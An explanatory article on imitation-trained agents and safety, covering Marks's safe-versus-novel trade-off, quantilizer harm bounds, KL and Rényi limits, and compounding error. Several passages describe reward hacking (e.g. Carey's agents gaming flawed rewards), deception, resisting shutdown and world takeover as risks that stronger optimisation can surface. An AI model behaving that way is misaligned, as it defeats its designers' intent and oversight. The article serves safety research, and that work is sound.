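# The Trade-off Between Safe and Novel Behaviour in Agents Trained to Imitate People

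## Imitation-trained agents and their distance from human data

Imitation learning is a family of methods for building agents, such as robots, game players and software assistants, from recorded behaviour. A computer records what a person or group, called the demonstrator, sees and does at each step of a task such as driving a car or playing a game. A training procedure then adjusts a model until it acts much as the demonstrator did in the same circumstances. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines the aim as approximating the demonstrator's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a driver's policy for a fallen branch might be to brake nine times in ten and steer round it the tenth time.

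The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as prediction. The model receives a recorded situation and assigns a probability to each possible action, and training penalises it more the lower the probability it gave to what the demonstrator did. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that demonstrations have the advantage of capturing details that are hard to write down, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

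A generative model learns the patterns in its training data and produces new samples that look as if they came from the same source. Language models, which continue a text plausibly, are a familiar example. An imitator is a generative model trained only to predict and reproduce a demonstrator's actions. Its training distribution describes which behaviours appear in the human data and how often each occurs.

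An agent trained only to imitate people plays like a typical person in its data, which includes mediocre games. A decision transformer can be directed to imitate the better ones. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) wrote out each recorded episode as a sequence in which every action follows the current situation and the total reward still to come, which is known because the episode is already over. They then trained a transformer, the network design behind GPT, to predict the actions. To use the model, an operator sets a target score, say 90 points, and the model predicts the next action in an episode heading for that score. If the action earns 10 points, the program lowers the target to 80 and runs the model again. With human data and a high target, the agent does at each step what a person on the way to a high score would probably do next.

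In the Atari experiments of Chen and colleagues, the demonstrator was a reinforcement-learning agent, not a person, and they sampled its recorded play. Giving the decision transformer a high target score helped in some games but not in others. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, it averaged 267.5 in Breakout, compared with 138.9 for the same network without a target score. In Qbert, it averaged 15.4 with a target score and 17.3 without one.

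### Marks's claim

In a 2022 post, *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks made a safety argument for this kind of agent by comparing it to an image generator. Searching for the image that a classifier rates most strongly as "cat" produces a mess of whiskers, ears and fur, while a generative model given the caption "cat" produces a normal picture of a cat. Marks suggested that, similarly, an agent that searches for whatever maximises a score may behave very strangely, while one that samples from high-scoring human behaviour should mostly do normal things. The drawback is that an agent that mimics people will not do much better than the best of them.

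Developers can get past the ceiling by adding an online phase, in which the agent acts, records its own episodes and trains on them. In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) built the version that Marks had in mind.

Marks described "an interesting tension between safe behavior and novel behavior" in how closely a model fits its human data just before the online phase begins. The better the fit, the safer we might expect the agent to be. A worse fit makes the agent more likely to try actions that a human would not have tried, which means broader exploration in the online phase and, "plausibly", faster improvement beyond human level.

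Marks described the safety reasoning as somewhere between "suggestive argument sketches" and attempts to justify an intuition, but likely enough to be right to deserve experiments. The post lists several. One would train such agents in small simulated worlds that reward cheating, and record whether cheating appears in the online phase and how abruptly. Another would measure how long an agent takes to find a known trick for unlimited points in Qbert.

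Surveys unrelated to Marks's argument also describe each half of the tension. According to *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), the decision transformer's training objective makes it less prone to choose actions from outside its data. *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) calls the same model conservative for the same reason, and counts this as an obstacle to online exploration. The general tendency is therefore not controversial, but Marks adds the idea that a designer could trade safety against speed of improvement by adjusting how well the model fits.

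### Two different gaps

"Closeness to human behaviour" can refer to either of two gaps. The first, fit error, is the gap between the demonstrator's policy and the base policy, which is the imitator's policy before anyone steers it or trains it towards reward. Fit error arises because the data are finite, the network is too small or training stopped too soon. The second, deliberate departure, is the gap between the base policy and the policy that results from steering or reward training.

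Fit error is accidental, so a poorly fitted driving model gives some probability to odd manoeuvres whether or not they increase reward. Deliberate departure from the human data makes actions more likely because they score well. These actions may include reward hacking, which means getting high measured reward in a way the designers did not intend. More data and a larger model reduce fit error but do not restrain an operator who asks for an extreme score. Limiting how far training may move the policy restrains deliberate departure but does not correct the imitator's mistakes.

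Marks's sentence about better and worse models is about fit error. An experiment might find that an agent learns faster when it is allowed to move further from its base policy, but that result would be about deliberate departure. It could hold even if inaccurate imitation were useless for exploration.

Designers sometimes add mismatch with the human data on purpose. Zheng and colleagues required their agent's entropy, roughly how widely it spreads probability over different actions, to stay above a set minimum, and they noted that one term in the training objective "explicitly controls the degree of mismatch" with the recorded actions. Marks read this minimum as a way of forcing the agent to be an imperfect model of people, and wondered whether its natural imperfections would have been enough. This mismatch still differs from a deliberate departure from human behaviour, because it spreads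 probability across actions without regard to which ones earn reward.

### Measuring the distance

The usual measure for both gaps is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For two policies P and Q in a single situation it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Each term compares how likely the two policies make an action, and weights the comparison by P. The total is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping P and Q changes the answer.

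Take a robot carrying a tray past a vase, with two options: go round the vase, or brush past it. The human demonstrator brushes past once in 1,000 trips and the imitator once in 10. Then

KL(demonstrator‖imitator) = 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.9) + 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.1) ≈ 0.10 nats

KL(imitator‖demonstrator) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.001) ≈ 0.37 nats

Other rates bring out the difference more sharply.

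| Demonstrator brushes past | Imitator brushes past | KL(demonstrator‖imitator) | KL(imitator‖demonstrator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| never | 10% | 0.11 | infinite |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 10% | never | infinite | 0.11 |

When the demonstrator is named first, the measure increases sharply if the imitator leaves out something people do, but only slightly if it adds something they never do. When the imitator is named first, the measure can increase without limit if the imitator takes an action that no human would take, which is usually the greater concern for safety.

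*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that behaviour cloning uses the direction that penalises omission. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how this can lead to a crash. Demonstrators avoid a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time, but the learner can only represent steering angles as a single bell curve of fixed width. Under the behaviour-cloning direction, the best fit covers both sides and so centres the curve on the tree. Under the opposite direction, the learner settles on one side and drives past. The crash depends on the learner being this limited, since a model flexible enough to represent "left or right, but not straight on" could match the demonstrators and have zero divergence in both directions. When a model cannot match them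 exactly, the direction determines which mistakes it makes.

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) says that reverse KL divergence, which penalises an imitator for doing things the demonstrator is unlikely to do, gives safer behaviour that may lack the demonstrator's variety. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* when they trained a small language model to imitate a larger one on mathematics problems. Reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 points but narrowed the range of answers. In the runs with long training sequences, the model was slightly less likely to get at least one of several attempts right than with forward KL.

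Developers generally measure fit error and deliberate departure using KL divergence in opposite directions. For fit error, the demonstrator comes first. Developers can measure this gap only indirectly, because nobody has access to a person's true probabilities. They observe the training loss, which equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends on how variable the demonstrator is. They can use the loss to tell which of two imitators fits better, but not how far either is from a perfect fit. For deliberate departure, the trained policy comes first and a reference policy, called the anchor, comes second. This divergence is easier to measure because both policies are models whose probabilities a computer can read. Its most common use is in a KL penalty, which reduces the reward in proportion to the divergence.

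The anchor is normally the imitator, not the person, and the trained policy's gap from the imitator does not simply add to the imitator's gap from the person. Suppose people never brush past the vase, the imitator does so once in 1,000 trips, and training towards reward raises this to once in 20. The trained policy is then only about 0.15 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the human policy is infinite because it sometimes does something people never do.

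### One action and a whole episode

All these figures are for a single decision. For an episode of many decisions, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that arise. The environment's behaviour cancels out because it responds to a given action in the same way whoever takes it. Zhao and colleagues give the sum in both directions, each averaged over the situations that the first policy reaches. Fit error puts the demonstrator first, so it averages over situations that people get into and does not cover those that only the agent would reach.

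Small differences between an agent and the people it imitates add up over many actions. Suppose a person chooses evenly between two options and an agent picks one of them 57% of the time. The divergence is about 0.01 nats per choice, and nobody could tell the two apart from one choice. Over 1,000 such choices the divergence comes to about 10 nats, and an observer who counted roughly 570 against 430 would have little doubt which was the agent. A commenter on Marks's post raised a version of this worry, that a series of actions, each drawn from a human-like distribution, can amount to a long-term policy that no human would follow. The worry applies because real imitators only approximate human probabilities, and their small errors can all lean the same way. If every action had exactly the human probabilities, given everything that had happened before, the total divergence would be zero and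 the problem would not arise.

### New actions and new results

"Novel behaviour" is also ambiguous. It can mean an action that people would hardly ever take in that situation, or a result that no person has reached. A new action can lead to a familiar result. For example, a robot that steers into a tree may be doing something no driver would do, but the result is an ordinary crash. The more important case is when a series of ordinary steps leads to a new result.

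Chen and colleagues trained a decision transformer on random walks through a network of points, and it produced the shortest routes when they asked for the highest return. Every step was one that a random walker might take. In a second task, an agent had to pick up a key in one room and later open a door in another. Random behaviour succeeded 3.1% of the time, and a decision transformer trained on 10,000 random episodes succeeded 94.6% of the time. But a plain imitator that saw only the successful episodes did equally well, at 95.1%, so here the method only made a rare result already in the data more common. Combining good parts of different episodes, called "stitching", is harder, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes difficulty with it as the central limitation of decision transformers. Chen and colleagues also report that the model could sometimes beat the best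 score in its data, as in Seaquest. Its average there was 2.5 on a scale where a professional scores 100, so this is weak evidence about going beyond human level.

Language models also show that outcomes can differ greatly even when nearly every step is familiar. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In one version, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 8% to about 25%, while the choice of next word-piece barely changed at more than 98% of positions in the text. Where it did change, the new top choice had been among the original model's top three more than 90% of the time. When the researchers let the original model write but replaced fewer than 4% of its word-pieces with the trained model's choices, accuracy rose to the trained model's level. However, the answers were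 not new to humanity, and the study compared the trained model with an earlier model rather than with people.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model found the first disproof of mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians could still follow it, and in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) they published a shorter version that they had checked themselves.

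Whether that proof contained a new action depends on how much counts as one action. Each line is a move that mathematicians can recognise and check, but nobody had previously made the theory work on that problem. A measure of closeness to human data that operates on single words or movements is mainly sensitive to small steps. An agent can therefore score well on it and still produce something that no person has produced, which may be a useful proof or a harmful plan.

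## How closeness to human behaviour limits harm

Marks gave several reasons to expect an agent that imitates people to be safer than one that searches for reward. One is that human behaviour reflects values that the reward leaves out. People carrying trays avoid knocking over a vase because they know nobody wants it broken, while a reward for fast delivery may not account for vases. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* points out that an agent that imitates these people is unlikely to knock the vase over, whatever the reward, because nothing like that happens in its data. For the same reason, the agent is unlikely to hack the reward, provided the people in the data did not cheat.

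Marks also argued that learning from records avoids dangerous trial and error. A reinforcement-learning robot may have to break a few vases before it learns what breaks them, whereas an imitator takes no actions until its training is over. Every method that learns only from recordings shares this advantage. Adding an online phase loses part of it, although the agent is already fairly competent by then.

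The broadest way that closeness to human behaviour limits harm is by making all unfamiliar behaviour rare, including deception and resisting being switched off, as well as better ways of playing Breakout. This protection doesn't require a list of forbidden acts, so it extends to harms that nobody foresaw. Mathematics can also be used to calculate how much more often, at most, an agent can do something harmful than its base policy would if it stays within a certain distance of that policy.

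### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, answered this question for a design called a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions the base policy might take by expected score, then picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to how often the base policy would take each one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option.

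Suppose a robot has records of 1,000 human trips past the vase, ranked by speed. A quantilizer with q = 10% keeps the 100 fastest and copies one of them at random. If only one of the 1,000 trips touched the vase, and it was among the 100 fastest, the robot copies it once in 100 trips on average. This is ten times the human rate, the most that q = 10% allows. If that trip was slower, the robot never copies it. A maximiser always copies the fastest trip, so if that trip touched the vase, the maximiser touches it every time.

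The general proof is short. Let B(a) be the base policy's probability of an action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Inside the top fraction, the quantilizer multiplies every probability by 1/q, which makes the total come to one. Outside it, the probability is zero, and an action on the border gets something in between. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ B(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm an action does, meaning any cost of zero or more that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

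Σₐ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ B(a) · h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base policy's expected harm. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the base policy's when q is 10%, and at most 100 times when q is 1%. The bound holds for any harm that is never negative, so the designer does not need to know what the harm is.

A comment on the post *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that Taylor's most important result was the companion theorem that no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score, rather than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by the researcher Ryan Carey, explains why the theorem holds. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, the guarantee fails when all the harm comes from that action.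 A policy with the guarantee must therefore keep every action within this cap. It maximizes its expected score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none, which is what a quantilizer does.

Marks prefers to steer a decision transformer by having the operator ask for an episode with a score in, say, the top 5% of those seen so far. This is an attempt to build a quantilizer. If the model matched the data exactly, no behaviour would become more than 20 times as common as it was in the data, but real imitators only approximate the people they learn from.

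### What the bound assumes

The bound is a multiple of the base policy's harm, so it is only useful if the base policy is trustworthy. If the base policy does something dangerous once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 1% may do it once in 10. Marks accepted that the approach only suits tasks that people can demonstrate safely, even if incompetently. Tending a kitchen or running a company plausibly qualifies, but managing a smart power grid is more doubtful.

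*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes the same limit in language models. A program draws many answers from a model, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. The more answers it draws, the more likely it is to return an unsafe one that the filter wrongly accepted. Limiting how much the selection step can raise any answer's probability caps this risk, however many answers the program draws, but cannot correct the filter's mistakes.

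The harm must also be limited in size. Suppose a one-in-a-million action would do as much damage as breaking a million vases. That action adds one broken vase to the base policy's expected harm, and a quantilizer with q = 1% could raise this to 100. If the rare action could be arbitrarily bad, the base policy's expected harm has no limit either, and the bound gives no guarantee. A commenter on the post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raised this problem, and a reply expressed doubt that useful limits on the harm exist.

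The proof above applies only when harm is never negative, so it does not cover hidden benefits that offset harm. For example, half of the ordinary things people do might have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so that the base policy has an average effect of zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 50% picks only from that half and loses 1,000 every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended the bound with a term for the largest possible hidden benefit, and in this example the extended bound gives exactly the loss of 1,000. Carey also proved that if hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee.

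*When to use quantilization* suggests that this last case is the right model for a fully general autonomous agent, since its actions could have enormous long-term effects, good or bad. For narrower tasks, the post sets conditions for using quantilization. Doing somewhat better than the human demonstrators must be enough, everything important must appear in either the reward or the demonstrations, and the agent must not make very large unseen benefits less frequent.

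Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In Video Pinball, a player could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. In Hopper, the agent was supposed to travel forward without falling, but it was rewarded for leaning forward. In Mountain Car, it was supposed to reach a finish line quickly, but it was rewarded for being far to the right. A reinforcement-learning agent gamed the reward in all three tasks and did badly by the intended standard. The quantilizers did better than that agent in every task. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 1% was substantially better in Hopper, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

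Video Pinball was the only one of the three where the theory gave a guarantee, so the results do not follow the theory closely. This may be partly because the theory assumes full knowledge of the base policy, but Carey had only a sample of human play. For Hopper, 1% of the 3,835 recordings is about 38 episodes to learn from.

The limit on harm also depends on whether the agent quantilizes whole plans or single decisions. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of five decisions can make a particular sequence of choices up to 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the decisions are independent and each does its own separate harm, total expected harm is still at most ten times the base policy's. This tenfold limit doesn't apply to harm that requires all five choices together.

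### Charging for distance from the base policy

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Developers of language models commonly use a KL penalty instead. If r(x) is the reward for an output x, the agent looks for the policy P with the highest value of

Σₓ P(x) · r(x) − λ · KL(P‖B)

where λ is the price of one nat in units of reward. With no penalty, the best policy always produces the single highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

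With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

P*(x) = B(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of B(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, rearrange the formula to get r(x) = λ · ln(P*(x)/B(x)) + λ · ln Z, and put that in place of r(x) in the objective. The terms in B cancel, leaving

λ · ln Z − λ · KL(P‖P*)

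The agent cannot affect the first part. The second part is zero when P equals P* and negative otherwise, so P* is the unique best choice.

This policy multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, so it is called an exponentially tilted version of the base policy. If λ is 1 and two outputs are equally likely under the base policy, the one whose reward is higher by 2 becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Halving λ raises the ratio to about 55.

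Korbak and colleagues showed that this is also a form of conditioning, like asking a generative model for a picture that fits the caption "cat". Suppose an examiner passes each output x of the base policy with probability exp(r(x)/λ). This is a valid probability only if no reward is above zero, which can be ensured by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward, without changing the best policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given that it passed is B(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z, which is exactly P*. The ideal agent trained with a KL penalty therefore behaves like the base policy conditioned on the examiner's approval. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the same result for an agent's whole sequence of states.

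The weaker the penalty, the more the examiner's approval changes the base policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a very weak one is close to taking the approval as absolute truth. Marks's post describes how a decision transformer could sample from the tilted policy without further training. The program draws a target score with probability proportional to the score's frequency in the data times exp(score), then uses the model to generate an episode with that score.

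A quantilizer also conditions on reward, but it only requires an output to be in the top fraction and gives no extra weight to outputs that exceed the cutoff by more. The tilted policy keeps giving an output more weight as its reward rises. If λ is 1, an output with a base probability of one in a million becomes as likely as all the others together once its reward is 13.8 higher than theirs, because e^13.8 is about a million. Marks was "more nervous" about the tilted policy, which can choose an action with high probability even if it is very unlikely in the human data.

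Developers can also limit the distance directly by stopping training when the KL divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. At the same KL divergence, the penalty raised the measured reward but not the true reward.

### One chance in a million

A limit on KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. If an event has a probability of one in a million under the base policy, a quantilizer with q = 1% can raise this to at most one in 10,000. Everything the quantilizer might do is 100 times as likely as under the base policy, so its KL divergence from that policy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

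Now suppose a developer allows any policy within 4.6 nats of the base policy. To find the highest probability p that the event can reach, divide all outcomes into those where the event happens and those where it does not. Merging outcomes in this way never increases the divergence, which follows from a theorem in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012). With b for the base probability, p must therefore satisfy

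p · ln(p/b) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ 4.6

Trying p = 0.38 gives

0.38 · ln(380,000) + 0.62 · ln(0.62) ≈ 4.88 − 0.30 = 4.58

which is just inside the limit. A policy that keeps the base policy's proportions within each of the two groups has exactly this divergence, so the event really can become about 38% likely. With a limit of 10 nats, the same formula allows about 76%:

0.76 · ln(760,000) + 0.24 · ln(0.24) ≈ 10.29 − 0.34 = 9.95

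The event can become certain at 13.8 nats.

The KL limit is much looser because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. At 38%, the event is 380,000 times as likely as before, but the logarithm of 380,000 is only about 12.8. That value gets a weight of only 38% in the average, and the rest of the policy's behaviour is hardly different from the base policy's. To guarantee the quantilizer's bound of one in 10,000 by limiting KL divergence alone, the developer would have to set the limit at about 0.00036 nats, which would leave almost no room for improvement.

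These figures are upper limits, and an agent reaches them only if the reward strongly favours the event. The tilted policy gives the event a 38% probability when the event's reward is about 13.3λ higher than that of everything else. If the event earns an ordinary reward, its probability stays near one in a million. The limit matters most for reward hacking, where the harmful action also has an unusually high reward.

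### Between the average and the worst case

KL divergence averages over everything a policy does, while the quantilizer's cap applies to its single most inflated action. Rényi divergence is a family of measures that connects the two. For a number α greater than 1, called the order, it is

D_α(P‖B) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σₓ B(x) · (P(x)/B(x))^α

Raising the ratio to a higher power gives more weight to the outputs whose probability has increased most. The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as its order α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α grows without limit. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats at every order, because everything it might do has the same ratio of 100. For other policies, the divergence increases with the order, so a limit of 4.6 nats excludes more of them at higher orders.

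Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, used these measures to limit how much one person's data can affect what a database reveals. The same inequality applies to agents. If the divergence of order α is at most D, then the probability of any event A satisfies

P(A) ≤ (e^D · B(A))^((α−1)/α)

At order 2 and 4.6 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most the square root of 100/1,000,000, or 1%. The table gives the maximum probability of the same event at four orders.

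| Order of the divergence | Ceiling at 4.6 nats | Ceiling at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL divergence) | 38% | 76% |
| 2 | 1% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.025% | 3.2% |
| No limit (largest ratio) | 0.01% | 2.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from raising the order slightly above that of KL divergence. But at any finite order, the guarantee is weaker for rarer events. In one of Mironov's examples, with order 10 and a limit of 0.1 nats, a 50% probability can rise by about a sixth, to 58.6%, while a one-in-a-million event can become more than four times as likely. Mironov notes that anyone relying on such a guarantee must therefore estimate the original risk first, which is hard for a disaster that has never happened. Only a cap on the largest probability ratio limits the increase in every risk to the same factor.

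The post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes agents that maximise their score minus a multiple of the Rényi divergence from a model of human behaviour. When the divergence is of order 1, such an agent follows the tilted policy, and as the order increases it approaches a quantilizer. A commenter adds that at orders close to zero, the agent is practically a maximiser.

The post also shows a drawback of the stricter methods in this family. Suppose a person and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the system cannot do it the way the person does, so its imitation of the person usually fills in the grid wrongly. A quantilizer built on that imitation will fail too unless q is very small, because correct grids are rare under its base policy. With a KL penalty, the system can solve the puzzle, but there is little assurance that it does so in a human way.

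*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models. It adds chi-squared divergence to the training objective to prevent overoptimisation, in which a model's measured reward rises while its real quality falls. Chi-squared divergence equals e^D − 1, where D is the Rényi divergence of order 2, so it penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than KL divergence.

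### More power, less safety

None of these measures distinguishes a useful surprise from a harmful one. *MONA* (2025) lists this, in a table of alternative safety methods, as a shortcoming of keeping a policy close to a safe starting point, because the distance is unrelated to risk. For example, a new cure and a new weapon that are equally improbable under the base policy are subject to the same limit.

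*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects, on this basis, that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base policy to the extent that it is more powerful. A model of a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in its base policy. Lowering q makes both more likely. The post adds that selecting harder may bring out something worse than a talented human, such as the model's imitation of a deceptive AI system posing as one.

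A commenter replied that the quantilizer is meant to be safer than agents that are not built from generative models, when the human data are safe and the task needs only light selection. The commenter added that nobody meant it to be safer than the generative model it is built from.

If a harmful action that people take one time in a million has the highest score, a maximiser takes it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 1% takes it at most once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer multiplies a risk by the full 1/q only in the worst case, when every harmful action is in the top fraction q by score. If harm is unrelated to score, selecting for score doesn't change the risk.

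But the objection is correct that a quantilizer's advantage over a maximiser shrinks as the designer lowers q to get better performance. At q = 0.01%, the quantilizer takes an action that a human would take one time in a million with a probability of at most 1%. At q = 0.0001%, that limit rises to 100%, so the quantilizer may take the action every time, as the maximiser does.

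## How a pure imitator can still go wrong

A quantilizer's expected harm is guaranteed to be at most a multiple of its base policy's, so it matters how much harm a pure imitator does, meaning one that nobody steers or trains towards reward. A pure imitator can drift into situations its demonstrators never encountered, and it can copy harmful things that people do. More speculatively, training might produce an imitator that contains a planner with goals of its own.

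### Errors that compound

Behaviour cloning treats each recorded decision as a separate prediction, but when the imitator acts, each decision affects what it sees next. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains how this goes wrong in driving. The imitator steers a little differently from the person, and the car leaves the centre of the road. The camera now shows a view that was rare in the recordings, so the next decision is more likely to be wrong, and the car often ends up off the road.

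Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of these errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. To see why, suppose that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. At each of T steps, there is a probability ε that the imitator would choose differently in the demonstrator's place, and each step can cost at most 1. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar situations. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε. In the worst case the imitator never recovers and pays the full cost at step t and every later step, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all the steps where the first mistake could come gives

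expected extra cost ≤ Σₜ ε · (T − t + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

or about half of εT². The general bound is the full εT², because ε may be only an average over the episode. If most mistakes come at the start, each can spoil nearly all T steps.

If a lap of a racing game takes 1,000 steering decisions, an imitator that errs once in 10,000 decisions makes a mistake in about one lap in ten. The mistake comes halfway round on average, and in the worst case it ruins the remaining 500 decisions. The expected loss is then about 50 decisions a lap, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only itself. In a race twice as long, a mistake is twice as likely and can ruin twice as many decisions, so the expected loss is about 200.

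Programs that predict sequences can have the same problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the one before. A predictor with a 1% error rate makes an average of one mistake in 100 outputs if someone corrects each output before it predicts the next, but about 29 by Kääriäinen's formula if it builds on its own outputs.

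Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The imitator first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, while the demonstrator records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. These corrections go into the data, a new imitator learns from everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, the data will soon include examples of how a person would steer back.

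DAgger helps most when mistakes are recoverable. If the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake with a total loss of at most u, the expected loss is about u · ε · T, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator itself gets into. With u = 10, the racing imitator would lose about one decision a lap instead of 50. The guarantee also requires a learner that can predict well across all the situations in the growing dataset. Bagnell says that either the prediction problem becomes too hard for the learner or one of the imitators produced along the way performs well.

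Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner was a simple linear rule that set the steering five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. According to Bagnell, it failed an average of three or four times a lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen.

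Another experiment used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program that had full access to the game's state as the demonstrator. The plain imitator often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planning program always jumped from some distance away and its recordings contained no examples of what to do right next to one. The imitators that practised and received corrections learned to get free.

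DAgger lacks one of the safety advantages that Marks claimed for imitation, because the agent has to make mistakes before anyone can correct them. It also needs a demonstrator throughout training, whereas an agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations does not.

### When longer tasks need not be much worse

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that quadratic growth, which had long looked like a basic weakness of behaviour cloning, depends on the conditions. The εT² result still holds for a given error rate per step, but they studied how good an imitator becomes with a given number of recordings. They considered the probability ρ that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at least once in an episode. They also assumed training with log loss, the usual choice for language models, which favours the policy that makes the full set of recordings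 most probable.

Suppose a candidate policy would depart from a consistent demonstrator in 1% of episodes. On average, it assigns a probability of 99% to the actions in one recorded episode and 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, to those in 1,000 independent recordings. The demonstrator's own policy assigns them a probability of one, so training will almost certainly rank it above this candidate. This calculation does not depend on the length of the episodes. With N candidate policies and n recordings, the probability ρ that the trained policy departs from the demonstrator in an episode falls to roughly ln(N)/n. A departure can ruin at most the T steps of an episode, so the expected loss is at most ρT, which grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square.

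This result requires a network that can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and that uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The demonstrator must also be consistent. Foster and colleagues proved that when the demonstrator varies, as people do, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the task's length, and in the worst case no method of correcting the imitator as it acts avoids this. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the demonstrators were reinforcement-learning agents, and the share of the total available reward that the imitator lost did not grow as episodes got longer.

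Many real imitators cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, for instance because a robot has a different body or poorer sensors than the person it copies. Such an imitator will make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that it must interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. Christiano makes the related point in *Against mimicry* that the outcome depends on how the system approximates an objective it cannot meet exactly.

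Compounding error therefore comes largely from imperfect imitation. The bound on the expected loss falls in proportion to ρ, and an exact imitator would get into trouble no more often than the people it copies.

### Are the mistakes useful exploration?

Marks's claim that a worse fit could speed up improvement requires some of these mistakes to be useful. In the discussion of the post, Marks suggested that an imitator might misjudge the angle of the ball in Breakout, or how many points an action is worth. It would then play like a person with a slightly different understanding of the game, and might discover things that other players had missed.

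A commenter replied that people explore by testing a particular idea over many steps, whereas an imitator's errors are more like random slips that each affect a single move. The commenter also expected a robot that strayed too close to the vase to behave wildly, because people keep their distance from it and so the data do not show what to do there.

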